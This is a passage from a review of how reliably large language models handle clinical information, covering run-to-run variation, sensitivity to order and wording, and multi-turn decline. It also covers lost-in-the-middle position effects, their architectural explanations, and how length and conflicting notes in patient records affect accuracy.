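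Similar total scores can hide changes in individual answers. In *Performance of large language models*, an older test on a cancer biology exam, GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 out of 335 on each of five attempts, yet 111 of its answers changed between the fourth and fifth. The scores stayed similar because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

More recent systems vary less. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, from August 2026, ran a classification task three times. Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the 408 items, so they differed on about 14 to 20. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions. Agreement was 0.87 to 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure compares the answers' scores rather than their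 content, so two different wrong answers count as agreement if both score zero.

Some of the measured variation comes from the grader. *TeleMedBench* (2026) scored the same recorded consultations three times, and 90.2% to 94.0% kept the same overall verdict. The changed verdicts in the other 6% to 10% came entirely from the scoring. A study that reruns the model and the grader together can't separate their effects on the results.

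### Wording and order

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested whether the order of clinical information affects a model's diagnosis. They gave three models based on Llama 2 all the information needed to diagnose 2,400 emergency patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions, and presented the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 percentage points. The largest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have needed to suspect the diagnosis before knowing which order to use.

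Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered another's on cholecystitis by 10.6. In Hariprasad's later test, telling the model to answer as a practising physician reduced accuracy for every model, by up to 21.5 points.

Hager and colleagues' results for Llama 2, a 2023 model, are out of date, but newer models are still sensitive to the order of findings. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on 1,050 published cases. The models received the findings one at a time, and after each one they either waited or gave a final diagnosis from a list of ten. Feng and colleagues marked the point at which the findings were enough to rule out the other nine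 diagnoses, then shuffled only the findings before that point. This changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

Part of that effect occurs because the model answers too early. If it answers after five findings, it has seen a different five in each order, so different diagnoses are not surprising. But many outcomes still differed when the model had waited for sufficient evidence in both orders, even though the probabilities it gave to the ten diagnoses at that point were nearly the same. The order seems to have affected what the model did with the evidence more than how it ranked the diagnoses.

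The effect of a fact's position in a long input is a related problem with its own literature. The cases here are short, and the order of all the information in them changes.

### Information spread over several turns

Clinicians rarely type a complete case into one message and instead add details as they read the replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how gradual disclosure affects performance. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks were not medical and included programming, elementary mathematics and summarising documents. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When all the pieces were given in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance,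 so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether models had become worse or only less predictable. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same task, a good run and a bad run were about 50 points apart. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. That first attempt stayed in the context and influenced every later reply.

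The decline persists in newer tests, although its size varies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used the same design and found losses in all five models it tested, with summarising the least affected task. *TurnFlow* (2026) took conversations that models consistently failed and put all the user's facts into one prompt, which made a substantial share solvable.

In medicine, much of the accuracy lost over multiple turns comes from answering too soon. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 cases in stages to 11 models told to wait until they had enough information. On the licensing-exam cases, GPT-5-mini was right 95.5% of the time when it received everything at once, but its first answer in the staged version was right only 76.5% of the time. By the final turn, its accuracy had recovered to 94.8%. When the question came last, accuracy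 was 95.0%. Laboratory results were particularly likely to prompt an early answer. When they came early, GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75.0% of cases.

This result is less severe than Laban and colleagues' finding that models get lost and do not recover. The task may explain the difference, since choosing another diagnosis from a list is easier than repairing a faulty program. The early error still matters if a doctor acts on the first answer.

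Models can also become less accurate when a user keeps suggesting diagnoses. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, simulated this by presenting the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time. On difficult cases from *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options together. When every option was wrong and the model should have rejected them all, its success rate fell by 29.5 points. A model can therefore be good at defending a correct diagnosis but much worse at maintaining that none of the proposed diagnoses fits.

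Performance also declines in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), built from patients' own questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first turn. The conversation may not explain the whole drop, because a patient's follow-up, unlike the split instructions, is a new question and may be harder. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) holds the case constant and finds that models diagnose psychiatric conditions less accurately when they receive information in sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept more of their accuracy than smaller models, but none did as well as when it had the full case.

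Search tools do not remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with seven retrieval methods on general-knowledge questions split over several turns. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Some systems failed because the conversational phrasing produced a poor search query, and others because the model did not combine the evidence that the search had found.

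### Voting, reasoning steps and fixed formats

Majority voting reduces variation between runs by asking the same question several times and returning the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is independently right 60% of the time. A majority of five runs is then right 68% of the time. If each run is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. Voting over several wordings or orders can also reduce the effects of wording and order, but it can't correct an error the model makes consistently. Hariprasad's accuracy figures for Gemma 2 were already majority votes over five wordings.

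*Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (2026) replaces the vote with a discussion in which several models propose and criticise answers before one is chosen. Results from single models varied by up to 6.83 points between runs on the hardest questions, and the group's results varied less. Neither voting nor discussion guarantees that the chosen answer is free of contradictions.

Step-by-step reasoning is meant to reduce contradictions within an answer and unsupported conclusions. Writing out the steps gives the model intermediate results to build on and lets the reader check them. Yet Polonioli cites research in which models reached correct answers through logically invalid steps, and well-rated reasoning can also accompany a wrong diagnosis. Asking the model to review its own reasoning does not reliably fix these problems. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy*, two small medical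 models chose between their own explanation and the reference explanation, and the choice sometimes depended on which came first.

Extra reasoning can make premature answers more common. When Feng and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of seven models, the share of diagnoses given before the evidence was sufficient rose to between 94.1% and 99.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 28.5%. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the performance of the two reasoning models declined about as much over several turns as that of the others. The reasoning models also wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions.

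Fixed output formats, such as a single letter or a form with named fields, remove variation in phrasing and make answers easy to compare. They can also expose some contradictions. If a form lists drugs to avoid in one field and the ingredients of the recommended regimen in another, an ordinary program can detect trastuzumab in both. The format does not affect whether the entries are correct or whether the model would give the same ones again. All of Feng and colleagues' models answered in a fixed format, and order still changed their diagnoses. Small models may also fail to follow the format. In Hariprasad's test, 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's responses to the licensing-exam questions contained no valid answer.

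When information is spread over several turns, the simplest remedy is to restate it. When Laban and colleagues added a final message repeating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it achieved with the complete instruction. Starting a new conversation with all the facts in one message also avoids the model's earlier guesses. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable token, worked well for single messages, but in conversations, good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points.

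Feng and colleagues also tried a check outside the model. The model proposes a diagnosis, and their system accepts it only after verifying the evidence cited for it, which directly targets unsupported conclusions. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models on their own benchmark, where each case has one correct diagnosis and ten candidates. A treatment decision like the invented patient's has no such list to check against.

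## Lost in the middle and the position of a fact

Changing the order of findings can change a diagnosis even in a short case. Lost in the middle is a narrower effect, in which a model answers less accurately when the fact it needs is in the middle of the context than when it is near either end. If a model overlooks the note about the invented patient's fall to 40% when it is in the middle of her record, but would use it at the start or end, its position caused the error. To test this, a researcher has to move only the note and keep the question and the rest of the text the same.

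### The 2023 experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with general-knowledge questions. They used 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google, each answered in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each query, the model received 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens, one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search program ranked most relevant among those without the answer, so they were often on similar subjects. They moved the answer passage to different positions and counted a response as correct if it included an accepted answer.

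Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was in the first or last passage and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. This model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the passage containing the answer. When the answer was in the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, the model scored lower than it did with no passages.

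A larger context window didn't help. When the passages fitted into both the standard version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the version with a window four times as long, the two versions had almost identical accuracy wherever the fact appeared.

A second test replaced language with pairs of random identifiers. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was least accurate for pairs in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the list made scores nearly perfect. The same change barely affected results with Wikipedia passages, where the model has to work out which of many similar texts answers the question.

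All of these models are now obsolete, but the design is still relevant to retrieval because Liu and colleagues chose it to imitate a system that searches for passages and gives them to a model. Twenty of their passages come to about 2,000 tokens, a small fraction of the median emergency chart. A search can therefore reduce a long record to a short context and still leave the important passage in the middle.

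### How the architecture favours the ends

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, traces the U-shape to causal masking and residual connections, two features of most language models. Causal masking lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Residual connections add each layer's output to the information already at each position, so a token keeps some of its own content from layer to layer.

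Before training, a model has not learned which tokens are relevant, so each token spreads its attention roughly evenly over the tokens it can see. Suppose the input has four tokens. After one layer, the fourth position holds an equal mixture of all four. In the second layer it averages the four positions again, but these are now mixtures themselves. Position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, position 3 is a third token 1, and position 4 is a quarter token 1. The share of token 1 in the final mixture is

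(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 52%

Token 4 appears only in the last of the four mixtures, so its share is (1/4) / 4 ≈ 6%. Masking favours early tokens because they can reach the final position by more routes.

Now suppose that each layer keeps half of what a position already holds and takes the other half from the average. The shares after two layers change as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
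|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Masking and residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The values in the second row form a small U. The last token gains most because the model predicts the next token from the final position, and the residual connection carries the last token's own content directly to that position.

For long inputs, Chowdhury describes position by a number *x* that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With *H* layers and masking alone, the influence of a token at *x* is

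(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

The average influence over all positions is 1. With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at *x* = 0.01, 0.69 at *x* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *x* = 0.9. A third layer changes these values to 10.6, 0.24 and 0.006. In a deep model without residual connections, nearly all the influence would go to the beginning. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. They also let some information skip most of the averaging, which keeps the influence of the middle from falling almost to zero.

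Chowdhury tested this prediction on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with inputs of 2,048 tokens, measuring influence as how strongly a small change to a token changes the model's final internal state. The predicted and measured curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. Switching off the position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, did not change the shape of the curve. The trained model had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, but the valley remained. Training raised the ratio of highest to lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000.

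Chowdhury states that influence, which the theory describes, does not directly measure whether a model retrieves a fact. The formula leaves out learned attention, the part of the model that finds relevant text. A token with little influence per unit of change may still determine the answer if the model has learned to attend to it. Chowdhury also does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome or that changes to position encoding are useless.

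In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) support parts of this account but also limit it. In trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they measured how much each layer relies on attention and how much on its residual connection, then used this to predict how a token's influence varies with its position. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. A version of the prediction that left out residual connections had a distance of 0.62. Unlike Chowdhury, they found that position encodings can favour recent tokens in trained models. They leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

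*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows mathematically that neither masking nor residual connections force a U-shape on their own. The shape also depends on the model's parameters, the data and how the model produces its output.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found a less symmetrical pattern when they measured four older models layer by layer, mostly on windows of ten words. The models' preference for recent words grew with each layer, while their weak preference for early words faded. This doesn't refute the masking account, because the researchers measured how much each position matters at a given layer, and information from early words may already have moved to the final position by the later layers.

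### What training contributes

Chowdhury's review also describes explanations based on what a model learns. In one, models learn to put surplus attention on the first token, where it does little harm, because attention weights have to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. Other researchers found that trained models give more attention to the ends of the context, whatever text appears there. When they subtracted this bias, the models made better use of information in the middle.

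Training data may also be a cause. In ordinary text, the most recent words are often the best guide to the next one, so a model gets little practice at finding a single fact far back in a document. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this idea by training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The trained model lost much less information from the middle of its context.

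*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through extra training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was initially least certain of the right answer when the relevant text lay 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank as training continued.

These results fit Chowdhury's theory if the architecture creates an initial bias and training determines how much of it remains. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) examined Dream-7B, which has no causal mask, so every token can attend to both earlier and later ones. The model had perfect accuracy at all positions in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer inputs it favoured text near the answer, with no advantage for the beginning. This is what one would expect if masking causes the preference for early tokens, though the test covered only one model, with 30 samples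 per position.

The 2023 experiment is harder to explain by architecture alone. Liu and colleagues included models that read the input in both directions before writing an answer. Position had little effect on these models' performance when inputs were no longer than those they had trained on, but a U-shaped curve appeared on longer inputs. Masking therefore can't be the only cause of the curve, and unfamiliar input lengths seem to contribute.

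### Smaller gaps in newer models

The U-shape has never held in every case. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often used facts in the middle better than facts at the start. In a chronological patient record, that pattern would make the oldest notes the most likely to be missed.

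The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to supply missing words or paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to supply a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this exception to superficial cues, such as shared words, rather than to good comprehension.

The most direct update of the 2023 experiment covers much newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents per question, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and reported the difference between each model's best and worst position. The models answered without extended reasoning:

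| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

All figures are percentage points. GPT-5.2's 2.1-point difference in English is about ten questions out of 500, so part of it may be chance. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. A model that is stable in English may be less stable in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's difference in Arabic, for example, was 6.2 points.

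Extended reasoning reduced the differences further. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the only two reasoning models in this part of the study, each had almost the same accuracy at every position. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to compare conflicting documents on 38.4% of these questions and had missed the most relevant document on 27.7%. A model could make either error with the invented patient's two ejection fractions.

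The comparison with 2023 somewhat overstates the progress. Liu and colleagues surrounded the answer with passages that a search had ranked as relevant, while Li and colleagues used random documents, which are easier to dismiss. Twenty documents, probably a few thousand tokens in all, are also far shorter than the median emergency chart, so the small gap at that length doesn't show that the gap stays small in a long record.

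Accuracy can also fall sharply when the question, rather than the answer, is moved to the middle of the input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of inputs of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding text consisted of other unanswered problems, four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were 16 to 56 points less accurate on problems in the middle than on those at the end. Three of the four models had reasoning switched on, so reasoning doesn't remove every position effect.

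Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be confusion about which problem to solve, which would make it an effect of competing text as well as position. Repeating the problem at the end of the 8,000-token inputs brought accuracy to within 4 points of the score for a problem placed only at the end. Clinical tools can avoid this version of the failure by putting the doctor's question after the record, but that doesn't help the model find a note in the middle of the record.

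Neither team tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and published benchmark scores may not make up for that. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for their four recent models and found programming and agent benchmarks, but none of the seven families of long-context tests they looked for.

### Position in real patient records

Basu's study is the closest to the clinical problem. Basu used MedAlign, a collection of 983 instructions with reference answers from clinicians, based on the records of 275 patients at one academic medical centre. For 366 items, Basu could locate the reference answer in the record and assign it a position from 0 (the oldest event) to 1 (the most recent). Six models responded to each item, giving 2,196 responses.

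Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20% to 30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70% to 80% through, a difference of 21.9 percentage points. But Basu's average accuracy for the middle of the record, from 30% to 70%, was 43.2%, only 2.0 points below the 45.2% for the rest.

Basu presents the larger figure as the worst-case risk and the smaller one as the average penalty. The larger figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares the best and worst of ten groups, chosen after the results were known. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 46.3% to 71.0% for the best tenth and from 23.2% to 52.5% for the worst, so each estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the other tenths are about as uncertain and position had no effect, the best and worst of ten independent estimates would still differ by about 21 points on average.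 Basu's confidence interval for the gap, 17.7 to 45.2 points, excludes zero, but chance alone would nearly always put the best of ten noisy estimates above the worst.

The curve also fits the usual definition poorly. The worst tenth lies outside Basu's own middle band, and the best tenth isn't at either end. Basu describes the whole range from 10% to 90% of the way through the record as the trough, but this range includes the best tenth as well as the worst. It contains 67.8% of the reference answers, less than the 80% expected if they were spread evenly.

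Two features of the design make it hard to attribute any of these differences to position. First, the study did not test the same fact at different positions. The questions with answers 70% to 80% of the way through the record were different questions about different patients, and they may have been harder. Second, a fact's position in the record was not necessarily the same as its position in the context. Three of the six models were versions of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens, less than half the length of the average record, so some answers may have been missing from the context altogether.

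The other three models, MPT-7B and two sizes of Vicuna, are also several years old, so the study can't show how often a current model would overlook the invented patient's 40%. A better test would place the same note, with its date unchanged, at several points in one record and ask the same question each time. Li and colleagues' method would work for this, with a full patient record in place of the 20 documents.

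### Two attempts at a remedy

Basu also tried changing the attention mechanism. In a differential transformer, the model computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a fraction of the second from the first, which is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant text. Basu trained small models of this kind to predict abnormal laboratory results and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.764 to 0.824 for anaemia and from 0.573 to 0.615 for high potassium, but fell slightly for low sodium and low platelets. The experiment didn't vary the position of any information, so the improvements aren't evidence that differential transformers fix lost-in-the-middle errors.

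The other approach was to select parts of the record before the model read them. Basu tested seven ways of preparing the record on 83 instructions from 74 patients, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model. The answers to 30 of the instructions lay in the middle band. Each search method supplied 20 sentences plus the five most recent events, and Claude Haiku judged the answers:

| What the model received | Correct, all 83 | Correct, middle 30 |
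|---|---|---|
| The record, cut off after 16,384 tokens | 3 | 2 |
| Keyword search | 2 | 1 |
| Keyword search without section headings | 1 | 0 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 2 | 0 |
| Keyword search, re-ranked by a second model | 1 | 0 |
| Combined summaries of the whole record | 12 | 6 |
| Basu's learned filter | 21 | 5 |

The learned filter, trained on other patients' questions and answers, scores each sentence against the question. It did best overall, but the summaries produced one more correct answer for facts in the middle. Basu warns that with only 30 questions, the individual differences between methods are not statistically significant.

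The comparison with the full record is also uneven, because the cut-off removed the latest events from long records while the search methods could choose from the entire record. Some of the filter's advantage may come from access to text that was cut from the full-record version.

Ordinary search did badly even though it appeared to find the evidence. Keyword search had a retrieval recall of 98.8%, but Basu counted a success whenever a returned sentence shared one word of at least four letters with the reference answer. Recall was 45.8% under a stricter check, which required a returned sentence and the evidence to support each other in meaning. The model gave no correct answers in the 38 cases that passed this check.

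Basu classified the 81 failures after keyword search and found that the model had answered from the wrong sentence in 64.2% of them. Sending only the top-ranked sentence, along with the recent events, raised overall accuracy from 2.4% to 12.0%. This suggests that the other sentences were distracting the model.

In a further check, Basu gave the model only the sentence containing the evidence and the five most recent events, but it still answered just 10.8% of the questions correctly. A context of six items has almost no middle, so most of these failures must have had other causes. Some questions needed several pieces of evidence, and a model with seven billion parameters may have been too weak for the task.

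The filter's success is difficult to interpret because it was right in 13 of the 52 cases in which none of its selected sentences met the one-word test for evidence. Basu concludes that selecting text to suit the question matters more than retrieving the exact sentence. But some of the 13 correct answers may have been guesses, and no clinician reviewed them. The invented patient's oncologist would still need to check a correct ejection fraction against the record if it came without a supporting note.

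## Length, duplication and conflict in long records

As a patient's record gets longer, the number of tokens grows, a given fact gets further from the question, and more statements resemble or contradict that fact. After the invented patient's ejection fraction fell to 40%, each new visit added tokens and pushed the note recording the drop further back. When a clinician copied the old heart findings into a new note, the record also gained another statement that the ejection fraction is 60%.

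These causes call for different remedies. If the harm comes from the distance between important notes and the question, a tool could repeat those notes next to the question. If it comes from the number of tokens, any shortening should help. But if it comes from contradictory statements, a short context that contains both ejection fractions could be as bad as a long one.

### Losses when models can recite the evidence

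Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that long input by itself harms a model's performance. They split short problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and simple addition into evidence and a question, then inserted essays between the two until the input reached about 30,000 tokens. The evidence always came first, where models tend to find facts easily, so a lost-in-the-middle effect was unlikely to explain any failure.

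In a separate run, the model had to repeat the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. The paper reports losses of 13.9% to 85% overall.

Du and colleagues replaced the filler essays with blank spaces, because essays might distract a model. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell by 48%. When the evidence was placed directly before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, without changing the position numbers of the evidence and question. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

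Those results come from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Larger commercial models did better in the test with blank spaces, with GPT-4o losing at most 8.5 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 at most 11. The recitation test shows only that a model can reproduce the evidence when asked. The model may not have used all of that evidence in the separate run where it worked on the problem.

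### How similar statements divide attention

The attention formula suggests another explanation. A fact with relevance score *s* receives exp(*s*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) of the attention, so high scores count for far more than low ones. A token that scores 10 has as much weight as about 8,100 tokens that score 1, while a near-copy that scores 9.5 has 61% of its weight. With invented scores, and each statement treated as a single token, the shares are as follows:

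| What surrounds a fact that scores 10 | Fact's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens that score 1 | 89% |
| 32,000 tokens that score 1 | 20% |
| Three near-copies that score 9.5 | 35% |
| 1,000 tokens that score 1 and three near-copies | 34% |

Three near-copies take as much attention from the fact as about 14,700 unrelated tokens. Length still matters in this example, since 32,000 unrelated tokens reduce the fact's share of attention to 20%. But if the model has learned to give unrelated text a score of −2 instead of 1, the fact's share is still 84% at the same length.

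Suppose the fact is the patient's 40%, and the near-copies are three later notes that repeat the 60%. Together the later notes receive 65% of the attention, nearly twice as much as the note with the correct value, even though each has a lower score. Copies of the 40% would also draw attention away from the original note, but they would contain the same value. So duplication is harmful or harmless depending on whether clinicians have copied the current value or an old one.

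### A test with rival values

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this explanation on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. (This is not the Liu who led the 2023 position experiment.) Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Liu changed only the surrounding text, keeping the context's length and the sentence's position fixed. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, each for a noun drawn from a list of 51, so some gave the river a different code.

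With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 in contexts up to 32,000 tokens. With competing filler in the same positions, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Three of the other models also remained accurate with neutral filler, though Liu reports this only for contexts up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens.

Nearly all of the loss came from direct contradictions. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. Codes for other nouns had very little effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one conflicting code typically cut the probability of the original code to about a quarter of its value without filler, and six or more cut it to about 3%.

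Part of this collapse comes from the test's design. The rival sentences have the same form as the original, and Liu describes nothing in the context that marks the original as correct, so the question has no determinate answer. With one rival, even a perfect reader would have to guess and would be right half the time. The 32,768-token contexts contained about 50 rivals on average, so a random choice among the codes would be right about 2% of the time.

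Earlier research that Liu cites is a closer parallel to patient records. In it, a model has to report the latest value of something that has changed several times. That question has a correct answer, but the earlier values interfere, and accuracy falls towards zero as updates accumulate.

Liu also measured the share of attention the models gave the original sentence. Across 126,473 trials, a measure based on this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while one based on length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, loss was almost zero until the share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so the measurements show that low attention predicts failure but not that it causes it. In contexts without a rival code, where there was little loss, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

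### Why masked text is a poor control

Du and colleagues' masking test seems to isolate the effect of length, because the model can attend only to the evidence and the question. Liu repeated the test with the river sentence. At 32,000 tokens, masking neutral filler reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did not reduce accuracy when visible.

Liu suggests that the loss may be a reaction to the gap that masking creates. The position numbers jump by thousands with nothing in between, which never happens in training. One of Du and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. On programming problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible blank spaces. If masking only removed distraction, it should not have made the loss larger.

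Long runs of blank space are not a neutral control either. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

These objections do not explain the losses with essays as filler, since essays are ordinary visible text. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning, and did not test visible filler beyond 4,000 tokens on the multiple-choice questions. The two papers also mostly study different tasks. Liu's models had to find a code, whereas Du and colleagues' models had to use the evidence to solve a problem. Asking for a patient's lowest recorded ejection fraction is like the first task, and asking which treatment suits her now is more like the second. A model might therefore answer the first question correctly and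 still do badly on the second because the record is long.

Du and colleagues improved accuracy by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then giving it a new, short prompt with only that evidence and the problem. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about a set of documents. The method depends on the model reciting the right text. If the model recited only the note with the invented patient's 60%, the second prompt would not show the conflict.

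### Larger models and misleading medical text

Similar text lowers accuracy less in larger models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 300 records in about 20,000 tokens, in which only the type of distracting record changed. Unrelated filler did almost no harm. When the distracting records had the same format as the correct record but concerned other people or things, accuracy was 88.9% for a Claude model, 96.7% for GPT-4.1 and about 85% for a Gemma model.

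Claude's 11.1-point drop was the only statistically significant one, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 22.2 points. Records whose subjects shared a surname with the correct subject reduced Claude's and GPT-4.1's performance less than other records in the same format did. This suggests that closer resemblance does not always do more harm.

In medicine, length and conflict can make each other worse. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) added misleading passages of one, ten or twenty sentences to medical questions. GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B lost more accuracy as the passages grew longer. For Claude Sonnet 4, each increase in length did less additional harm. All three models are older than those available in December 2026, and the passages were written to mislead, whereas an outdated note is usually a true statement about an earlier date.

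### Outdated entries in real records

Studies disagree about whether models are less accurate on longer medical records. *MedicalBench* (2026) reports almost no correlation between a note's length and how accurately models extracted medical concepts from it (0.02, 90% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, accuracy fell as records became longer and the decisions required more complex evidence. A model that got an early decision wrong for a patient was more likely to get a later one wrong for that patient, so some records may be harder than others.

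In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, which tested questions about individual patients, the effect of record length depended on the model. The study divided the records into four groups by length, the longest running from 11,635 to 26,739 tokens. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Qwen3-30B lost little accuracy on longer records, while a 7-billion-parameter model lost much more. Each group contained different patients, so the researchers attribute the differences between groups to the patients' cases as well as to length.

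None of these comparisons separates the effect of conflicting information from that of length, because longer records tend to belong to sicker patients, whose diagnoses, drugs and test results have changed more often. A researcher could separate the two by taking a real record, adding notes that repeat an outdated value, and removing the same number of tokens of unrelated text, which would increase the number of contradictions without changing the length.

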